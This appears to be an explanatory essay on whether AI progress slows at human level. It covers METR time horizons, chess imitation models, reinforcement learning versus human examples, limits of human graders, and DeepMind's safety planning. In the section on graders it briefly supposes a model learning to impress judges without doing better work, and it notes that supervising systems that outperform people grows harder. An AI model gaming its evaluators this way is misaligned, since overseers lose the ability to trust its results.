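where f′ is the slope of f at the current horizon. Suppose each doubling of task length usually adds one unit of difficulty, and ability rises by one unit every six months. The horizon then doubles every six months. In a flat stretch where a doubling adds only a quarter of a unit, it doubles every six weeks. Once past that stretch, it returns to six months. An analyst would see a burst of progress followed by a sharp slowdown, even though ability had risen steadily all along.

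An open-ended scale can therefore have an apparent bend too, caused by a change in how much harder tasks become as they get longer.

Nguyen and Fithian tested whether their curve was just fitting noise by repeatedly setting aside whole families of related tasks and predicting the results on them. Both versions of their method that they tried predicted better than a slightly improved version of METR's on all 12 combinations of scoring rule and weighting. Much of the gain came from six systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and for most individual systems the difference was within the margin of error.

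For the strongest systems, the old and new methods give nearly the same success curves. The reanalysis therefore gives no reason to dismiss the 12-hour estimate or return to the S-curve that failed to predict it. It matters more for GPT-4-era models, because some of their new horizons fall outside METR's original 95% margins of error. The flat stretch probably caused part of the rapid growth in horizons as models went from a few minutes to half an hour.

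Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the ability estimates without converting them into minutes. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match) and more closely than the corrected horizons did. METR's straight-line assumption seems to have distorted the horizons in a way that made its chart show ability accurately.

The line stays nearly straight when the vertical axis is ability on METR's tasks, so the chart can be used to look for a slowdown in ability. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. They point out that the horizons are estimated without using release dates, so the fitting method didn't create the trend.

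### Where METR's tasks run out

METR's longest tasks take people about 30 hours. To measure a system's time horizon well, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon, including some that the system usually fails. When the horizon approaches 30 hours, METR has almost no tasks left that the system usually fails.

Suppose again that a system's odds of success halve each time a task doubles in length. With a 60-hour horizon, it would solve about 67% of 30-hour tasks, and with a 120-hour horizon about 80%. On ten such tasks, the difference would be one or two successes, so METR could easily miss a full doubling of the horizon. One faulty task, or one whose length was measured wrongly, could also make the horizon appear to double when it hadn't.

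Running a system on the same task many times adds little information. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases, a system's repeated attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed, whereas the baseline method would predict about 60%. Only adding more long tasks would help, and those are expensive because people have to complete them too.

METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR's chart ends in May 2026 with Claude Mythos, whose value of "at least 16 hours" is only a lower limit. Measurements of earlier models show that progress didn't slow before that point. The chart can't show whether or how the doubling time has changed for later models. If METR kept plotting about 16 hours for each new system, the chart would level off because the tasks can't reliably measure higher values.

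Longer tasks would extend the chart, but Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising with task length as it has so far. If difficulty rises more steeply for tasks that take a human more than a day, horizons could seem stuck at a few days even while ability improved at the same rate. If difficulty levels off there instead, horizons could jump to a week or more with little change in ability.

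The results also apply mainly to software. METR found only a weak link between how long video-understanding tasks take people and how well AI systems do on them, and Mertens and colleagues found the same across a broad range of economically relevant work. Where that link is weak, a time horizon can't reveal a slowdown at human level or any other level.

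## What could cause a real slowdown at human level

OpenAI's models improved at about the same rate on GPQA Diamond before and after they passed the experts, and OSWorld shows no slowdown either. If something does slow AI at human level, its effect must be too small to detect on those tests, limited to other kinds of task, or still to come.

Four causes are plausible. Language models may approach the ability of the people whose writing they learn from. Human graders may be unable to reward answers better than their own. Developers may stop working on a task once AI matches people at it. And a training method may stop producing gains before its successor is ready, at a level that is near human only by coincidence.

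The table shows what each cause would look like in the data. It mentions reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the behavior that scored well more likely. The score can come from a person's opinion or from an automatic check, such as testing whether a program runs.

| Cause | Percentage tests | Log-odds | Open-ended scales | Models before and after reinforcement learning |
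| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learning from human text | Scores flatten near the human baseline, even if it is far below 100% | The line bends at the baseline on test after test | Progress slows near the level of the people in the data | Text-only models level off; models trained on automatic checks keep improving |
| Limits of human graders | Scores flatten only where people judge the answers | The line bends only where people judge the answers | Chess ratings and code speed keep rising; work that people must judge stops improving | Training on human ratings stops helping; training on automatic checks still helps |
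| Developers losing interest | Scores flatten soon after parity, and few new systems appear | The line bends on neglected tests only | Progress slows on neglected tasks only | Little difference |
| A training method running out | Scores flatten at different heights but around the same date | Lines bend around the same date on many tests | Progress slows around that date too | Models trained the old way stall; progress picks up with the new method |

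### Learning from human text

A language model starts by learning to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of human writing. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) accept that imitation can make a system competent at many things people do, but doubt that it can make one superhuman at many important tasks. They argue that the data that could still improve a strong system will soon be used up, and that new theorems or technologies aren't in the data because nobody has discovered them yet.

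Silver and Sutton argue that a system that had learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one that had learned from people 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People had to run experiments to get past those ideas, and they think AI systems must do the same. They also describe progress from human data alone as "demonstrably slowing", but give no measurement.

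*LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* makes the strongest forum argument for a limit ("FOOM" is slang for runaway self-improvement). It treats a language model as a simulator of the people who wrote its training text. A very large model could portray an average person better than any novelist or actor, but that person would still be average. On this view, a model's predictions could keep improving long after its answers stopped getting better.

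In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, disputes the general idea, arguing that predicting text can take more skill than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. Whoever wrote the page only had to multiply 101 by 103 to get 10,403. A model that reads the page from left to right sees 10,403 first and has to factor it, which is much harder. Similarly, physicists writing a paper can report a result they measured, but a model has to predict it from the description of the experiment.

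A reply to *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* makes the same point about simulated people. The model has to predict both what people would guess and what they will experience, so it could benefit from understanding physics or politics better than any of them does.

These replies show that the training task has no built-in limit at human level, but not that a real model will learn the superhuman parts. One critical comment on Yudkowsky's post compares the problem to predicting lottery numbers, which people can't do even though they would benefit from it. A model has limited capacity, and most of it will go to whatever reduces error the most. Learning to factor large numbers, for example, would improve predictions on very few pages.

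Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed in a comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that models trained to predict text should eventually become much smarter than people. But he added that the training objective alone doesn't determine how a model does its most useful thinking. If the model mostly follows the steps a person would take, its useful ability could stay near human level for a long time, even though the objective rewards going further.

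### How a copy of many people can beat each of them

A model that imitates a crowd can outperform the crowd's members because their mistakes partly cancel out. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Transcendence* by training small language models to predict the next move in human chess games from the website Lichess. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The training data included the moves and result of each game, but not the board positions or the players' ratings.

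The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both performed at a rating of about 1500 in games against Stockfish, a chess program. This put the first model about 450 to 500 points above the best player in its data, a lead that normally gives an expected score of over 90% against that player. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform the players it learned from.

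The gain depends on how the model chooses its moves. It assigns a probability to each possible move, and a setting called temperature, τ, controls how strongly it favours the likeliest one. If p_i is the probability of move i, then

chance of choosing move i = p_i^(1/τ) / Σ_j p_j^(1/τ)

At a temperature of 1, the model makes each move about as often as the players did, including blunders. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model used this way can't beat the best of the experts it learned from if they all contribute equally to every situation. At a temperature close to zero, the model nearly always makes the most likely move, which amounts to a majority vote.

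Suppose 40% of players find the good move and the other 60% split evenly between two blunders. A model that imitates these players finds the good move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 90% of the time at 0.1. But if 40% of players make the same blunder and only 30% find the good move, lowering the temperature to 0.1 cuts the model's success from 30% to 5%. Lowering the temperature works like taking a vote among the players, so it removes mistakes they make separately but reinforces the ones they share.

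This could explain why the model trained on players up to 1500 gained nothing. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the moves of the stronger groups. They suggest that a 1000-rated player plays like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't play like a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. However, all three models were the same size and ended up near the same rating, so about 1500 may be the limit for a network of that size playing from a list of moves.

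If experts have more of their mistakes in common than beginners do, pooling people's answers will help less as models start to imitate more skilled people. Progress could then slow at the level of the experts' consensus, which is somewhat above the typical expert. Zhang and colleagues caution that cancelling errors isn't evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could.

Other kinds of pooling don't depend on random mistakes. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) derives five ways an imitator can come out ahead, and noise in people's answers is only one of them. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* tested three with simulated experts who wrote about a made-up world:

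- With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, a model reached more than 80% accuracy. Their wrong answers were scattered at random, so the 20 or so experts who were right about a fact usually formed the largest group.
- A model can also learn from whoever knows the subject. This works if experts write more about what they know, as when lawyers write most of the text about law.
- It can combine facts that no single expert has. One expert may know where a person was born and another which country that town is in.

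Combining facts comes closest to discovery, because nobody knew the answer beforehand, but the separate facts were in the training data. None of this helps when the missing fact has to be found by experiment.

### Training on results instead of examples

Reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its examples if something other than a person scores its attempts. Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language. It started with about 100,000 proofs based on human work, then generated about 100 million more. Software checked them, so a correct proof earned a reward even if no mathematician would have thought of it. AlphaProof became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

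Recent experiments comparing the two kinds of training on the same task have had more mixed results. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) started with a model that scored 0.311 on the hard part of a benchmark. Training on 1,200 correct worked examples raised its score to 0.785. In the same pilot, 15 steps of reinforcement learning without the examples left the score at 0.314.

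In the full study, Sagtani and Garg found that 60 steps of reinforcement learning after the examples added 0.22 percentage points on familiar kinds of problem, which could easily be chance, and 0.33 points on less familiar ones, which was barely statistically significant. The method compares several answers to the same question and strengthens the better ones. The model's remaining mistakes were mostly the same in every attempt, so there was often no better answer to strengthen.

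Reinforcement learning does have this limit. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a group of eight attempts will include a success only about 8% of the time, and if it never solves the problem, the method has no successes to learn from. But 60 steps is a short training run, and the examples had already been enough to solve most of the benchmark. The study therefore shows that good examples can be the more efficient way to teach a task people have already solved, but it can't show which method would take a model further beyond human performance.

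*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) ran reinforcement learning for longer, normally 500 steps, with a 20-billion-parameter language model as the grader. It compared this with training a model to imitate answers from a 120-billion-parameter model. Imitation made the trained model worse at mathematics, probably because the new examples overwrote some of its existing abilities. The imitated answers came from another AI system, so the result doesn't establish a limit on learning from people.

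Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Imitation* that training on examples and reinforcement learning are less separate than they look. They proved that training on examples also teaches a model an implicit scoring rule, then used that rule for reinforcement learning. The resulting models followed instructions better than models trained only on the examples. Models can therefore learn more from human examples than they would by copying alone, although the scoring rule still comes from people.

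Perhaps the clearest sign that rewards don't tie a model to human behaviour is that researchers who want to keep it close to human behaviour add a separate reward for that. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) describes how training on correctness alone ignores the structure of human solutions, for instance when a model repairs faulty code. The paper adds a second network, trained to distinguish the model's work from a person's, and rewards the model when that network mistakes its work for a person's.

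All of these experiments compare training methods with each other, but the question is how models trained by each method compare with people. A direct test would take two copies of a model and tasks where skilled people score about 50%, then train one copy on human solutions and the other using automatic checks. If human examples impose a barrier, the first copy should level off near 50% and the second should keep improving.

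Without such a test, the evidence has to come from the record scores. They count against the strong version of the claim, which is that a system that starts from human text stays near the level of individual experts. GPT-6 Astra scored well above every expert figure on GPQA Diamond, and Anthropic's models far exceeded the human reference figure for speeding up code.

The weaker claim, that text alone can't take a model much beyond people, is harder to judge because OpenAI's models since o1 have also learned through reinforcement learning. Silver and Sutton would expect such models to pass the experts. Also, a person wrote every official answer on GPQA Diamond, so a model could get them all right by pooling what people already know. The test can therefore reveal a barrier at the level of one expert, but not one at the limit of all human knowledge.

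### Graders who can't recognise a better answer

Many tasks have no automatic check, so developers often ask human raters to compare answers, then train the model to produce the kind the raters prefer. Silver and Sutton argue that this usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on a model's performance, because it can't learn a better strategy if the raters don't appreciate it.

The ceiling would form gradually. If graders pick the better of two answers 90% of the time, 100 comparisons give 90 votes for the better answers and 10 for the worse, a net of 80 votes for the better answers. At 55%, the net is 10, and at 50% it is zero. Below 50%, which can happen if the worse answer sounds more convincing, training makes the model worse.

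"Impenetrable" is probably too strong, though, because many people can follow a proof they could never have found, or see that one plan is better than another. The limit is therefore the best work that graders can recognise, which may be well above the best they can produce. Graders can also take more time, use tools or get help from AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan to use AI to help people supervise systems that outperform them. Shah and colleagues expect supervision to become harder as the gap widens.

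Silver and Sutton propose rewarding models for the consequences of their actions. A cook who reads a recipe can only guess whether the cake will be good, but someone who eats the cake can report whether it was. Both are human opinions, but only the second lets a model discover a recipe that experts would have rejected. For tasks such as improving someone's health or running a company, the consequences may take years to appear and have many causes besides the model's actions.

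Steady progress on GPQA Diamond, OSWorld or chess is not evidence against a limit of this kind, because an answer key, a grading program or the rules of the game decides the score. The results carry over least to work such as strategy advice, literary criticism or choosing which research question to pursue. Programming is only partly checkable. An engineer can time a program to see whether it runs faster, but has to judge whether colleagues will find it easy to maintain. Better reasoning on checkable tasks may well help with the rest, but scores on those tasks don't measure how much.

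Progress on these tasks is also hard to measure, because the same people may both train the model and judge it. On GDPval, such judges could flatten the win rate, or inflate it if the model had learned to impress them without doing better work. Forecasting avoids this problem because forecasts are scored against actual events. A forecasting test on questions that experts normally settle by judgement would therefore be one of the better ways to look for a grader's ceiling.

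### Developers who move on at parity

Progress on a task could slow at human level because developers stop working on it. Once AI matches people at the task, a new achievement elsewhere will attract more attention than further gains, so developers may move on. Ability on the old task may then improve only as a side effect of general progress. Suppose log-odds had been rising by 2 units a year, half from general improvements and half from work aimed at that task. If developers dropped the task at human level, the rate would fall to 1 unit a year, even though nothing prevented faster progress.

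Fewer attempts also lower the record score directly. If the scores of new systems vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 20 systems will score about 1.4 points higher, on average, than the best of 5. Near a test's maximum score, that difference could account for a year's apparent progress.

Researchers can easily test this explanation by running newer general-purpose models on a benchmark that developers have stopped working on. If the newer models do much better, the curve was flat because few people were submitting systems. If they do no better, either ability has stalled or the benchmark has no valid points left to gain.

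On the tests with the best data, developers stayed interested after their systems reached human scores. Systems set five more records on OSWorld after first passing the human score, and OpenAI's GPQA Diamond scores kept rising for 21 months after its models passed most of the expert figures. Vals AI stopped running GPQA Diamond on new models only when the best systems scored almost the same, far above most of the expert figures.

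It is more plausible that developers neglect the last few errors on easy tasks, such as the real mistakes that Vendrow and colleagues found models making on old benchmarks. Developers may not fix these until customers want to leave a system unsupervised, when the same mistakes would do more harm.

### One method runs out before the next is ready

A training method often brings large gains at first and smaller ones later. Overall progress stays smooth if a new method arrives in time, and otherwise slows everywhere until one does. In Ge and colleagues' two-part model of time horizons, for example, gains from reasoning take over as older improvements fade.

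Human text is the resource most likely to run short, and Silver and Sutton differ from DeepMind on this point. Shah and colleagues cite a study of whether developers could train a model in 2030 with about 10,000 times GPT-4's compute. It considered electricity, chips, data and the time signals take to pass through a network, and found that none of them was likely to prevent it. Online text would keep growing, and there are vast collections of images, sound and video. Silver and Sutton are concerned with a narrower category, data good enough to improve a system that is already strong, which could run short even while plenty of other text remains.

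A shortage of useful text would probably start to slow AI progress near human level, because people wrote the text. Unlike a barrier specific to human level, it would also slow progress on tests where AI was still far behind people or already far ahead.

The slow stretch in OpenAI's GPQA Diamond scores before its first reasoning models may be a small example. Scores were at 49% when it ended, below every expert figure, so it looks more like a gap between methods than a barrier at expert level. But this is one company's record on one test, and the ability estimates by Ho and colleagues kept rising in 2024, so the slow stretch wasn't clearly part of a general slowdown.

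A gap between methods is the only one of the four causes with even this much support in the record. The next gap could come at any level of AI performance. If it came when AI matched people on many important tasks, it would look like a human-level barrier on most charts. The best evidence against a barrier would be that progress had also slowed on tests where AI was far from human level.

### DeepMind's assumption that there is no human ceiling

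In planning for safety, Shah and colleagues assume that AI abilities won't stop improving at the level of the most capable people. They point to systems that are already far better than anyone at chess, Go, or predicting protein shapes. They also argue that AI is becoming more general, so superhuman performance should spread to more tasks. They have looked for a principled argument that progress must stop at human level and haven't found one.

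They call this last piece of evidence "somewhat anecdotal" and acknowledge that such an argument may exist. They would also be surprised if more compute, more data and better methods stopped producing gains over the following five years, but call that outcome "certainly possible".

Their examples of superhuman systems all come from tasks with a clear measure of success. A game has a winner, and researchers can compare a predicted protein shape with one found by experiment. They show that computers have no general barrier at human level, but they are little evidence about systems that depend on human judgement to learn. Silver and Sutton's case against human ratings comes close to the principled argument that Shah and colleagues couldn't find, but it applies only to systems whose rewards come from people's opinions. DeepMind's assumption covers more methods, including search and learning by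 trial and error.

Shah and colleagues assume only that progress won't stop at human level, so it could still slow there. That assumption is enough for safety planning, because preparing for superhuman systems that arrive late would waste some effort, but developers who count on a ceiling that doesn't exist may be unable to supervise what they have built. Even if the quality of AI work never exceeded that of human work, Shah and colleagues note, AI systems could still achieve far more than people do by running at much greater scale and speed.
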